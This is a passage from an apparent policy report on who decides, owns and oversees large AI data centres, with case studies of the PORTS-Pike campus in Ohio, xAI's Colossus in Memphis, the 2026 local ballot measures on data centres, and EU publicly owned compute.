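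Most of the electricity will come from new gas plants. A fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) lists $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, as part of a trade agreement in which Japan obtained lower American tariffs. Under the memorandum that the two governments signed in September 2025, the US president chooses the projects. The two countries split the income equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States receives nine-tenths. WCHI Easy 1350's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026) quotes the economists Gabriel Lade and Jialiang Chen, who write that the US government will own the plants. If they are right, a private data centre will get most of its power from publicly owned plants.

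The companies also own parts of one another. SoftBank is the parent of SB Energy and a large investor in OpenAI. In January, OpenAI and SoftBank together invested $1 billion in SB Energy as part of Stargate (OpenAI, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that OpenAI also holds rights to buy SB Energy shares and that Nvidia has made $3 billion of commitments to SB Energy. OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in the success of its landlord, SB Energy, and Nvidia has a financial interest in the success of both companies.

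### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Nvidia disclosed its guarantee in its securities filing for the quarter ended 26 July. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* summarises the filing, which describes a "residual value guaranty" covering data centre, power and transmission costs. The guarantee applies to the first nine buildings, which have 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity. Nvidia has an option on the other eight.

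Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains how the guarantee works. It takes effect if OpenAI misses required lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease. The owner then tries to recover money by finding another tenant or selling the assets, and Nvidia generally owes

payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered

up to a total of $105 billion. Suppose the guaranteed value of a building were $10 billion and a replacement lease were worth $7 billion. Nvidia would pay $3 billion, and OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that amount, though a bankrupt OpenAI might not be able to repay it.

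Nvidia can also take over the lease, help find a new tenant or arrange a sale. If it took over the lease, the dominant supplier of AI chips would also decide who could use several gigawatts of them. If it found a new tenant, it would have good reason to prefer one that buys Nvidia's chips. SB Energy would remain the owner unless there was a sale. None of the reported remedies gives a public body a say in who replaces OpenAI.

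OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI is lower than expected everywhere. Empty data centres would then be hard to let, and Nvidia's own sales would probably be falling just as the guarantee came due. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 per cent during one day in July on reports that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion (Fortune, 2026). In Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*, the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh said of the companies, "They're basically all bankrolling each other."

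### Which public bodies can refuse

No public body votes on the campus as a whole. SB Energy describes it as "multiple standalone projects", and agencies review the parts separately.

| Public body | What it can refuse | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Energy | Further leases of federal land | Leased about 189 acres by April |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | Permits to fill streams and wetlands | Delayed after SB Energy changed the project area; the published schedule aimed for late December |
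| Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) | Water-quality certification, air permits and stormwater permits | Had approved one stormwater permit by October; called the water-quality application incomplete in July and asked for more information |
| Ohio Power Siting Board | Certificates for large power plants and high-voltage lines | Hearing on the first gas plant due on 10 December; the line to the campus also needs approval |
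| Pike County commissioners | A development agreement and local tax exemptions | Approved non-binding terms on 18 November; no final agreement |

The Army Corps can refuse a permit if a practicable alternative would do less damage to wetlands and streams, and it cannot issue one if Ohio EPA denies the water-quality certification. In June, a federal council that coordinates permits accepted the project into FAST-41, a programme that sets a public timetable for the reviews but does not waive environmental law.

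These reviews have already changed the plans. SB Energy first applied to build on more than 1,000 acres of private land, but by November it had cut this to less than 500. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that the federal council said the company had made a significant change to avoid a cultural site. SB Energy told Forster it removed the parcels for several reasons, including to keep the development in one piece. It still plans the same total capacity and says that some of its projects are not in this application. The permit process appears to have protected the cultural site without making the data centre smaller.

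The Power Siting Board's decisions matter more for the eventual size of the campus. The board has no authority over the data centre buildings, and OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on AEP's existing equipment. A refusal would therefore not stop the first tenth of the campus, but nearly all of the rest depends on new power plants and lines. The developer is seeking approval for a gas plant of up to about 2 gigawatts, so the board will have more decisions to make as the campus grows.

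However, the board seems unlikely to refuse. Its voting members are mostly heads of state agencies, and in November it approved two gas plants for data centres in central Ohio (Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*). Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* contrasts one of these approvals with renewable energy projects that have failed because of local objections. Since 2021, Ohio law has let county commissioners ban large wind and solar farms, but not gas plants, from most rural land.

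The Department of Energy has mixed responsibilities, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It leases out land, supervises a radioactive cleanup and promotes the project. In October an assistant energy secretary visited Cincinnati to praise the investment, according to *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026).

### What residents and officials think

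More than 100 people came to SB Energy's open house on the gas plant in July, and Inside Climate News found no organised opposition. Gina Doyle, who lives about three miles from the site and opposes the project, thought people were quiet out of loyalty to the old plant, because almost everyone had worked there or knew someone who had. Another opponent, Terri Slater, thought the area was too poor to turn anything down. Pike County has one of the lowest median incomes in Ohio. Dennis and Deborah Hopkins, who will be able to see the power plant from their front windows, had refused an offer for their house.

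On 24 November, the county commissioners held a public session on their draft terms. About 100 people attended, and each speaker had three minutes. *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) describes residents speaking about noise, water, contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, and letters from land buyers. The county's lawyer, John Oberle, told them that "nothing has been decided" and said that the project would bring 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers, about as many people as now live in the county.

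Elected officials have mostly supported the campus. SB Energy published statements from a US senator and three state legislators, who emphasised jobs and the companies' promise to pay for their own power. It also published one from Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, who said the county had helped to win the Cold War and now had "another chance to lead". He had sounded more cautious in July, when a reporter asked what would happen if the project failed. Montgomery said the county had asked the company the same question, because it did not want to be stuck with buildings that nobody could use.

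The job forecasts vary. In March, the Department of Energy promised more than 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent ones. By August, the companies expected 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, though the 35,000 would not all be working at the same time. J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026) cites federal projections of more than 1,000 permanent jobs on a five-year timeline. Some of the difference may come from counting different phases, but the varying figures make the promise hard to check.

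### The $80 million fund and the county's terms

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises things such as local hiring or parks, usually in return for local groups' support. In an influential early case, the developer of an entertainment district in Los Angeles signed one in 2001 with a coalition of residents, unions and community groups. The developer agreed to pay for parks and to aim for a living wage in 70 per cent of the permanent jobs. These contracts can also disappoint. In the Atlantic Yards project in Brooklyn, the developer funded some of the groups that signed the agreement and never hired the independent monitor it had promised. An agreement is useful to residents if it contains measurable promises that someone independent of the developer can enforce.

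SB Energy promised $40 million for the community in March, and OpenAI added $40 million in August. Press reports put the cost of the whole campus at up to $500 billion. Eight gigawatts would cost about $300 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, and $400 billion at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion, so the reported cost is at the high end of what one would expect. The combined $80 million is 0.016 per cent of $500 billion. It still comes to nearly $3,000 for each resident of Pike County, which helps to explain why local officials welcome it.

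The payments the county is negotiating are much larger. Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) puts them at $3 billion to $4 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 data centres. But most of this money would replace taxes. Pike County's term sheet (2026) offers each building a full property tax exemption for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion, of which $120 million would be due by September 2029 whether or not any building was running. It would pay the rest in yearly payments of $5.4 million per building.

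Whether that is a good deal depends on what the buildings are worth. At a tax rate of only 1 per cent of market value, a building worth $541 million would owe the same $5.4 million. Nvidia's guarantee averages up to $11.7 billion per building, which suggests that they are worth far more. The comparison is rough, because the guarantee also covers power and transmission, and Ohio does not tax most business equipment. The county would need an independent valuation to know how large a discount it is giving.

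Another $300 million would arrive in three parts, as SB Energy obtained construction loans for the first, third and fifth buildings, if a new county port authority exempted building materials from sales tax. The largest remaining item, $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in guaranteed sales tax payments, still depends on the company's talks with the state. The term sheet also does not settle whether yearly property payments would continue for an empty building. It sets them "per operational building" but elsewhere requires them for buildings "actually built". If OpenAI defaulted, a great deal of school funding could depend on which wording the final agreement used.

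The commissioners had little time to study the document. The negotiators finished it at 1.30 in the morning on 18 November and the board approved it that day, according to Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*. The presiding commissioner said the board had previously seen only parts of it. The board took public comments six days after approving it. The terms are not binding, so the commissioners can still change them.

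Few of the promises to residents are enforceable yet. The county will be able to sue for its payments only after it signs a final agreement. OpenAI plans an Ohio Community Compact to turn its general principles into specific public measures, but it is still consulting residents on the compact's contents. It has promised a yearly report on local hiring, community spending, water and energy, but has not named an outside auditor or set a penalty for missing a target.

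The promise to protect other electricity customers is stronger, because AEP Ohio can write it into contracts and the state's special electricity tariffs can back it up. The commitments between the companies are the strongest. Nvidia's guarantee has defined triggers, a maximum payment and remedies for default, all of which lenders would require. Pike County could ask for the same terms in its own agreement, along with a bond or bank guarantee to cover the removal of abandoned buildings.

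### Flyvbjerg's remedies for megaprojects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, has studied why very large projects often cost more than their promoters forecast. In 2002 he and his colleagues Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten went over budget, and actual costs were on average 28 per cent higher than the estimates. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. Honest mistakes should become rarer with experience and should sometimes overestimate costs, so the three concluded that promoters had often understated costs deliberately to win approval.

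Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed this in 2018, arguing that many overruns come from changes made to a project after the first estimate, and that the data could not show an intention to deceive. Their objection weakens the accusation of lying more than it weakens the case for doubting early forecasts.

PORTS-Pike may be less prone to cost overruns than a dam or a railway. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports average overruns of 16 per cent for fossil-fuel power plants and 8 per cent for transmission lines, compared with 120 per cent for nuclear power. At those rates, the gas plants would go over budget by about $5 billion and the lines by about $340 million. The book also recommends building from many similar parts, so that workers improve with repetition, and the project's 17 data centres of equal capacity fit that advice. But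 SB Energy has never built anything like this, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026) reports that SB Energy's co-chief executive calls it the largest construction project in the world.

Flyvbjerg's work on accountability is more relevant to the county. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003), which he wrote with Nils Bruzelius and Werner Rothengatter, argues that a project's promoters often lose little if it fails, while people who had no part in the decision bear the losses. It proposes four remedies.

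**Transparency.** They wanted governments to publish forecasts, have independent experts review them and let the public question the results before deciding. PORTS-Pike has had many public meetings, and Oberle counted 25 open houses. But residents learned some of the most useful facts, such as how few buildings would stand on federal land, from documents that SB Energy had to file for investors. An independent review of the job forecasts and the tax exchange would cost little compared with the sums involved.

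They wanted governments to define what a project should achieve before choosing a design, so that alternatives could compete. At PORTS-Pike, the companies and federal officials chose the site and size first. OpenAI intends to agree on public measures with the community during construction, which is too late if the measures are meant to influence the decision.

They wanted governments to settle the regulations and decide who would pay for any additional public works before committing to a project. The promise that SB Energy will pay for transmission meets this requirement fairly well. The rest of the project does not, because officials broke ground eight months before the county had a draft of its terms.

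**Private money at risk.** They recommended that private investors provide at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, because people who could lose their own money would check the forecasts more carefully. The data centre appears to do well by this standard, as its guarantee comes from Nvidia, not taxpayers. But Nvidia is a less sceptical judge than an ordinary lender, because its revenue from one generation of chips at the site could exceed the most it could lose on the guarantee, although only part of that revenue is profit. The guarantee also gives other lenders less reason to check whether OpenAI will be able to pay. The gas plants do worse because so much of their money comes through an agreement between governments. If the campus closed early, the two governments could be left with power plants much larger than the region needs.

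### The five questions

SB Energy decides whether to build, within the limits set by OpenAI's leases, Nvidia's guarantee and the lenders. Public bodies decide on individual permits. The federal government has had the most influence of any of them because it offered land and arranged finance for the power plants.

SB Energy will own the data centres, and the federal government will reportedly own the gas plants. The companies have not announced who will own the chips, which cost more than the buildings. Nvidia expects revenue from the chips, so the buyer will presumably be OpenAI or a company that leases them to OpenAI, as in Anthropic's arrangement.

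OpenAI will allocate the campus's compute. Pike County can negotiate over taxes, water and roads, but its draft terms set aside no computing time for the public. OpenAI has offered Ohio's college students $84 million of credits, about $100 each for one academic year, but the offer gives the state no say in how the compute is allocated.

Environmental agencies can inspect the campus's effects on water and air, and investors can read SB Energy's accounts. OpenAI's promised reports will cover jobs and resources but not what the computers are running. The federal government may see some of OpenAI's models before release under its voluntary framework, which applies wherever OpenAI trains them.

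Several public bodies can still stop large parts of the campus, but each will lose most of its influence once it issues its permits or signs its agreement. After that, lenders and Nvidia will have more power than the county to change how the site operates. Federal ownership of the gas plants could preserve some public influence, because an owner can attach conditions to the sale of power. The commitments in the Department of Energy's fact sheet cover electricity supply and bills, cleanup, jobs and community money, but none limits who may use the compute.

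## Memphis and the November 2026 ballots: local control over data centres

The Memphis City Council never got to vote on whether Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), could build its Colossus data centre in the city, whereas Pike County's commissioners can still vote on the terms they offer SB Energy. *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom* (Blackmore, 2026) explains that the company moved into an old Electrolux factory that already had industrial zoning, and that Memphis had no real rules for data centres. Memphis was still writing its rules in November 2026, when dozens of American towns voted on data centres.

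### How Colossus came to Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced xAI's Colossus project on 5 June 2024. The mayor, the Chamber's leaders and the head of the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, already knew about it, some of them under confidentiality agreements. Most council members heard about it when the public did. xAI had machines running in the factory 122 days after it began work.

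The utility could supply only about 50 megawatts that summer, less than Colossus needed. TVA's presidentially appointed board must approve any new load above 100 megawatts, and it approved 150 megawatts for Colossus on 7 November 2024, about two months after the site started operating. xAI paid for a new substation, which the utility connected the following spring.

To cover the shortfall, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In January 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15 of them. That spring, aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, showed 35. The company and the county health department said portable turbines could run for up to 364 days without an air permit. The lawyers replied that federal law had no such exemption for machines this large. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, and the nearest homes are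 in and around Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that freed slaves founded in 1863. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice on 17 June that it intended to sue, and on 2 July the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said in a new rule that turbines of this kind need permits even if they sit on trailers.

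By then the company had expanded across the state line. In 2025 it bought an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed turbines there to supply Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, which is nearby. Mississippi's regulators also let temporary turbines run for a year without a permit. In January 2026 the governor announced that xAI would build a $20 billion data centre in Southaven as well. That spring the state approved 41 turbines, and the NAACP sued in federal court over the ones that had already been running. South Memphis residents who live close enough to breathe the exhaust cannot vote in Mississippi.

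City leaders have defended Colossus mainly for its tax revenue, since it offers only a few hundred permanent jobs. Memphis has agreed to spend a quarter of the tax it collects from Colossus within five miles of the site. According to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, that share was $3.3 million in the 2026 financial year, which implies a total of about $13 million. The council's plan would put $1.4 million into home repairs and other housing needs, and $500,000 into paying workers to clean up the neighbourhood. The money is useful to a poor area, but even the full $13 million is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic may pay to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, although that rent also has to cover chips and power.

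The rental agreement changed whose AI the site runs, and it needed no approval from anybody in Memphis.

### A pause until March

In August 2026 SpaceXAI revealed plans for a fourth data centre, on land it already owned. One council member learned of the plans from social media, according to Wittenberg's *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (2026). Three members, including the council's chair, proposed a moratorium, a temporary pause on issuing new development approvals (City of Charlotte, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The Memphis version would have stopped building permits and site plans for new data centres (Hardiman, *Council committee passes data center pause*), but it would not have affected the sites already running.

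The sponsors first asked for a one-year pause so that the city could write standards into the local development code. The weekly Memphis Flyer reported that Memphis had no rules on noise, community investment or how close a data centre could be to schools and homes. One councilwoman asked whether a pause would expose the city to lawsuits. The chamber opposed the pause, and Councilman Philip Spinosa offered a framework of rules. A community organiser told the council that residents had not requested the framework. By October the sponsors wanted an 18-month pause, and one meeting had led to a fist fight at City Hall (Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*).

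On 20 October the 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. The shorter pause ends in early March 2027 if counted from the vote. The accompanying draft law lists the strain that large data centres can put on electricity, water, wastewater, emergency services and air quality (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The council discussed permanent rules on 9 November but did not vote on any, and it has set aside several competing proposals while it drafts the permanent rules (Daily Memphian, *Proposed Memphis data center regulations start to show up in writing*).

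Any rules the council writes will be narrow. "The only thing that we can do is land use," Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said, adding that Musk had been able to come because the land was zoned industrial. Better zoning rules could have forced a public hearing in 2024, and they might still do so for the fourth site. They would not give the council a say over TVA's power supply, the turbines in Mississippi or who rents the chips.

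### Forty-six votes out of 47

Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states in 2026. Greenwood reports that voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Forty-one of the votes took place on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, and 21 of those were in Ohio. Redbud Consulting, which also tracks the measures, counted 45 that day, but found the same single result that did not favour tighter control.

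The measures varied widely. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two advisory votes in Illinois among the measures that passed on 3 November. Others set zoning rules or required a public vote on any project above a certain size. A few results counted as restrictive because voters turned down something a developer wanted. In Wilmington, Ohio, for instance, about 80 per cent of voters rejected the rezoning of four rural sites for a $6 billion data centre.

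Developers are building a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. In April, the city's voters passed an initiative on development subsidies by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 to 34 per cent (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). It concerns "tax incremental districts", which set aside the growth in an area's property tax to pay for development there. Under the initiative, the city needs voters' approval before it creates a district with a base value of $10 million or more, or with project costs above $10 million. The city had already created the district for the campus, so the rule affects only later projects. A judge had let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could invalidate the result (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year*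 (2026)).

**Trenton, Ohio.** Residents proposed an amendment to the city's charter that would prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, about a twentieth of the capacity of a single building at PORTS-Pike. The council refused to put it on the ballot. The charter required signatures from a tenth of the "electors", which the council took to mean all 8,197 registered voters and the residents took to mean only people who had cast ballots. On the residents' reading, they had more than twice the signatures they needed, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously agreed with them, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The amendment then passed with 80 per cent of the vote. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that its organisers hope to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. The amendment probably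 won't affect four Amazon buildings already under construction nearby.

More than 87 per cent of voters in the village of Perry, Ohio, chose to set conditions on data centres instead of banning them. Under the rules they approved, a developer that wants a local tax break must accept noise limits and offer the village financial guarantees. Pike County's negotiators have not yet secured guarantees of this kind.

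Bans work best when they pass before construction starts. In Monterey Park, California, a ban passed by 86 to 14 per cent in June and covered at least one project that was almost ready for construction (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026)). Voters in Ashville, Ohio, voted to block a campus already under construction. American law often protects a developer who has permits and has begun work, so the courts may have to decide whether the vote can stop the project.

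Some petitions never reached a ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. Whether a town can vote depends a good deal on state law and on its clerk's decisions.

### The exception

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, has had a similar experience to Memphis on a smaller scale. Applied Digital is building a data centre there for Oracle to use. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with the company in July 2025, the public found out about the project in August, and the council approved it in September. Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives in Harwood, said in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*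 (Rogelberg, 2026) that residents had about three weeks' notice before construction began. Applied Digital replied that its projects involve many public meetings, well beyond what the law requires.

Swartz and his neighbours wrote an amendment to the town's charter. It would have required large projects to get an independent technical review, publish more information, hold at least one public hearing and obtain written findings based on "substantial" evidence. It would not have banned anything, and it exempted the existing data centre. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

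The mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the reviews would cost too much for a town that size and would affect businesses other than data centres. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the local chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against the amendment. Swartz also complained that a rewritten summary on the ballot made the proposal sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary.

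Harwood's voters rejected a review process for data centres, so headlines calling it the town that voted for data centres were exaggerated. The measure was one of the mildest of the year, yet it lost while outright bans won easily elsewhere. A ban is simple to explain, whereas opponents of a review process can campaign against its costs and paperwork. That is unfortunate for anyone who wants towns to bargain over data centres instead of just refusing them.

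### Money and motives

The industry has spent heavily on politics, but mostly on candidates. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates, began with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly gave $50 million each. Employees of AI companies organised a rival group that relies on small donations. Spending on the local measures is harder to add up because their committees file reports in many places. The results suggest money did not decide many of these measures, and in Harwood a few mailers may have been enough.

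An organiser told Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, that people in northern Florida raised electricity bills more than any other issue when canvassed at home. Voters elsewhere worried about water, noise, farmland and the strain on local grids. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults in July and August, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area (Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*). Majorities of both Democrats (68 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said this. About half of all respondents thought data centres were mostly bad for household energy costs and for the quality of life nearby.

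These complaints are mostly about the local effects of data centres, not about who controls AI. Brookings thinks opposition to data centres has merged with opposition to AI, and quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll that gives this view some support. In the poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI and data centres, so the answers don't show whether voters feared losing their jobs or disliked diesel generators. A developer could meet most of the voters' objections by supplying its own power, recycling its water and building quietly, and still control just as much compute.

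Votes also tend to happen where people are already angry. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' petitions, Mahoney reports, and 77 per cent of those who voted on the measures opposed data centres. Opposition in the country as a whole is probably only a little lower. In a Gallup poll from May, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. The choice of towns may explain some of the landslides, but not why the results went against data centres.

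| Question | Colossus in Memphis | A town with a ban like Trenton's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether it is built? | The company, on land already zoned industrial; the council has paused new approvals until March 2027 | Voters, within the town's boundaries |
| Who owns it? | SpaceX, with outside investors | No large data centre to own; ownership elsewhere stays the same |
| Who allocates its use? | SpaceX and its tenant, Anthropic | The same companies as before, at other sites |
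| Who can inspect it? | Air regulators for emissions, and the city for building rules | Nobody gains a right to inspect sites elsewhere |
| Who can stop or change it? | Courts, air regulators and, through the power supply, TVA | Voters before construction, but seldom after it |

### Where refused projects go

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures that Brookings cites. The total combines cancellations with delays, which matter much less. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 3.4 gigawatts, or more if the project values exclude servers. Developers have proposed 87 gigawatts in Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia alone (Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*). Much of that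 is speculative, but the national build-out is clearly far from stopping.

Tucson, Arizona, has the best-documented example of a project that continued after a local veto. In August 2025 the city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used the city's reclaimed water. The vote did not stop the project, which stayed on the same land outside the city limits, but it led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water. By contrast, Google withdrew a proposed campus in Indianapolis the following month, as neighbours had wanted, just before the council was due to vote.

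Moving a project is hard because a new grid connection in a crowded area commonly takes four to seven years, as Gibbs reports. A developer that loses a site with a connection may lose years, and in that time its rivals will have bought several generations of chips. Refusals are also spreading to places with no pending applications. Boise, Idaho, had none for very large data centres when it imposed a moratorium a week after the elections. Stock and Thornton (2026) report in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting a Pause* that the places reconsidering data centres include some of the industry's main growth areas. One town's veto mostly moves a project elsewhere, but several hundred could raise the cost of the whole build-out, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

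### Governments that can overrule a town

American towns have only the powers that their states give them. "We can't just ban an industry," a township trustee in Ohio told WYSU (2026). "What we can do is regulate it." The nearby village of South Bloomfield got around this limit by abolishing all its industrial zoning, which keeps out factories as well as data centres.

Developers have tested these limits in court. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle were to use. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township had unlawfully excluded a legitimate use of land. Within weeks the township settled and let the project proceed. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reports that Governor Gretchen Whitmer was later caught apparently telling Oracle's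 chief executive, "We're used to people saying no and doing it anyway." Nashville has had more success so far. Its council paused data centres and agreed to seize one developer's land near the zoo. The developer sued, and a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit, though the company planned to amend its complaint.

States can also change the rules directly. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts large state-certified data centres from local zoning and noise rules, and gives the host county only 30 per cent of the property tax. New York, by contrast, announced a one-year moratorium in July 2026, and *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes the industry's fear that other Democratic states would copy it. Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium, and voters in several Maine towns then passed their own. In the year to August 2026, only about 11 per cent of new bills on data centres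 offered or increased incentives, compared with 32 per cent in the previous few years (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

Ohio voters could decide in 2027 whether any town in the state may host a large data centre. The group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, but it missed the deadline for the 2026 ballot, which required 413,487 signatures. Ohio bases that number on turnout in the last election for governor, so this November's record turnout has made the next attempt harder (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

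Congress has so far left local zoning alone. On 1 December the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to the president. The bill speeds up federal approval of power lines and other energy projects. This weakens the public's ability to block a data centre indirectly by opposing the power line it needs, but a town could still refuse a building permit.

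### The case against local vetoes

Supporters of the build-out say that data centres are essential infrastructure, bring investment and help the United States compete with China. If that is true, a local veto lets a few hundred people block something that would benefit millions. Every town would like AI services but would prefer the data centres to be built elsewhere. If every town can refuse them, the country could end up with too few, leaving most people worse off. Housing has followed this pattern for decades in American cities where neighbours can block new buildings.

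Local vetoes also push projects out of organised towns and into places that are too poor to refuse, or into countries where nobody asks the residents. They may even concentrate control of compute. When new sites become scarce, existing ones become more valuable, and Google can afford lawyers, private power plants and a dozen simultaneous applications, while a new cloud company may have money for only one application. A ban could therefore protect the largest AI companies from competition, even if voters support it because they distrust those companies.

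The reply is strongest on the question of who decides. A national need is a reason for Congress or a state legislature to choose sites openly, compensate the neighbours and answer for the choice at the next election, but it does not justify a confidentiality agreement between a mayor and a developer. Residents of Memphis and Harwood learned of the projects too late to weigh the national interest against their own. The comparison with housing is also imperfect. People need homes near their work, whereas a data centre can go almost anywhere with power and fibre, so a refusal in one town does less harm. The United States also already has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, so it is hard to argue that the country cannot wait for a public hearing.

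Neither side has a good answer to the concentration of power, because neither approach gives the public a say over who uses the machines. An override would let companies build faster, while the measures on the 2026 ballots proposed limits on land, electricity, noise and subsidies.

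## Publicly owned compute in Europe, the United States and California

A government can influence who uses AI compute by paying for some of it, as the European Union, the US government and California have begun to do. Europe already has a network of public supercomputers for AI work, the American programme began as a pilot, and California has passed a law on public compute but has no machine yet. All three efforts are starting small, and companies own most AI supercomputing capacity.

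### Europe's AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. Its members are the EU, all 27 member states, several neighbouring countries and two industry associations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) caps the EU's contribution at €4.1 billion, which the participating countries must at least match.

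In 2024 the European Union gave EuroHPC JU the task of running AI factories. Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it. There are now 19, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU owns its most powerful machines, and public research centres host them. The largest, JUPITER, is at Jülich in western Germany. Of its €500 million cost, the EU paid about half, and the German federal and regional governments paid the rest. In November 2026 JUPITER was fifth in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)).

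A Governing Board makes the main decisions. Under its statutes, which are on EUR-Lex, the European Commission and each participating country appoint one representative. The Commission holds half of the votes and must cast them as a block, and the countries share the other half. The industry associations have no seat. To select a gigafactory, the next and larger kind of site, the board needs the votes of the Commission and of at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population.

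Voters influence the board only through their governments and the Commission. The European Parliament gave an opinion on the 2026 regulation but had no vote on it.

### Gigafactories and the public as a customer

In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids to build up to seven gigafactories. The 2026 regulation allows it either to pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or to promise to buy computing time. It chose to buy time, and its *Tender Specifications* (2026) limits the public authorities to the role of "strategic anchor customer". A consortium of companies and other investors has to raise most of the €4 billion to €5 billion or more that each site will cost.

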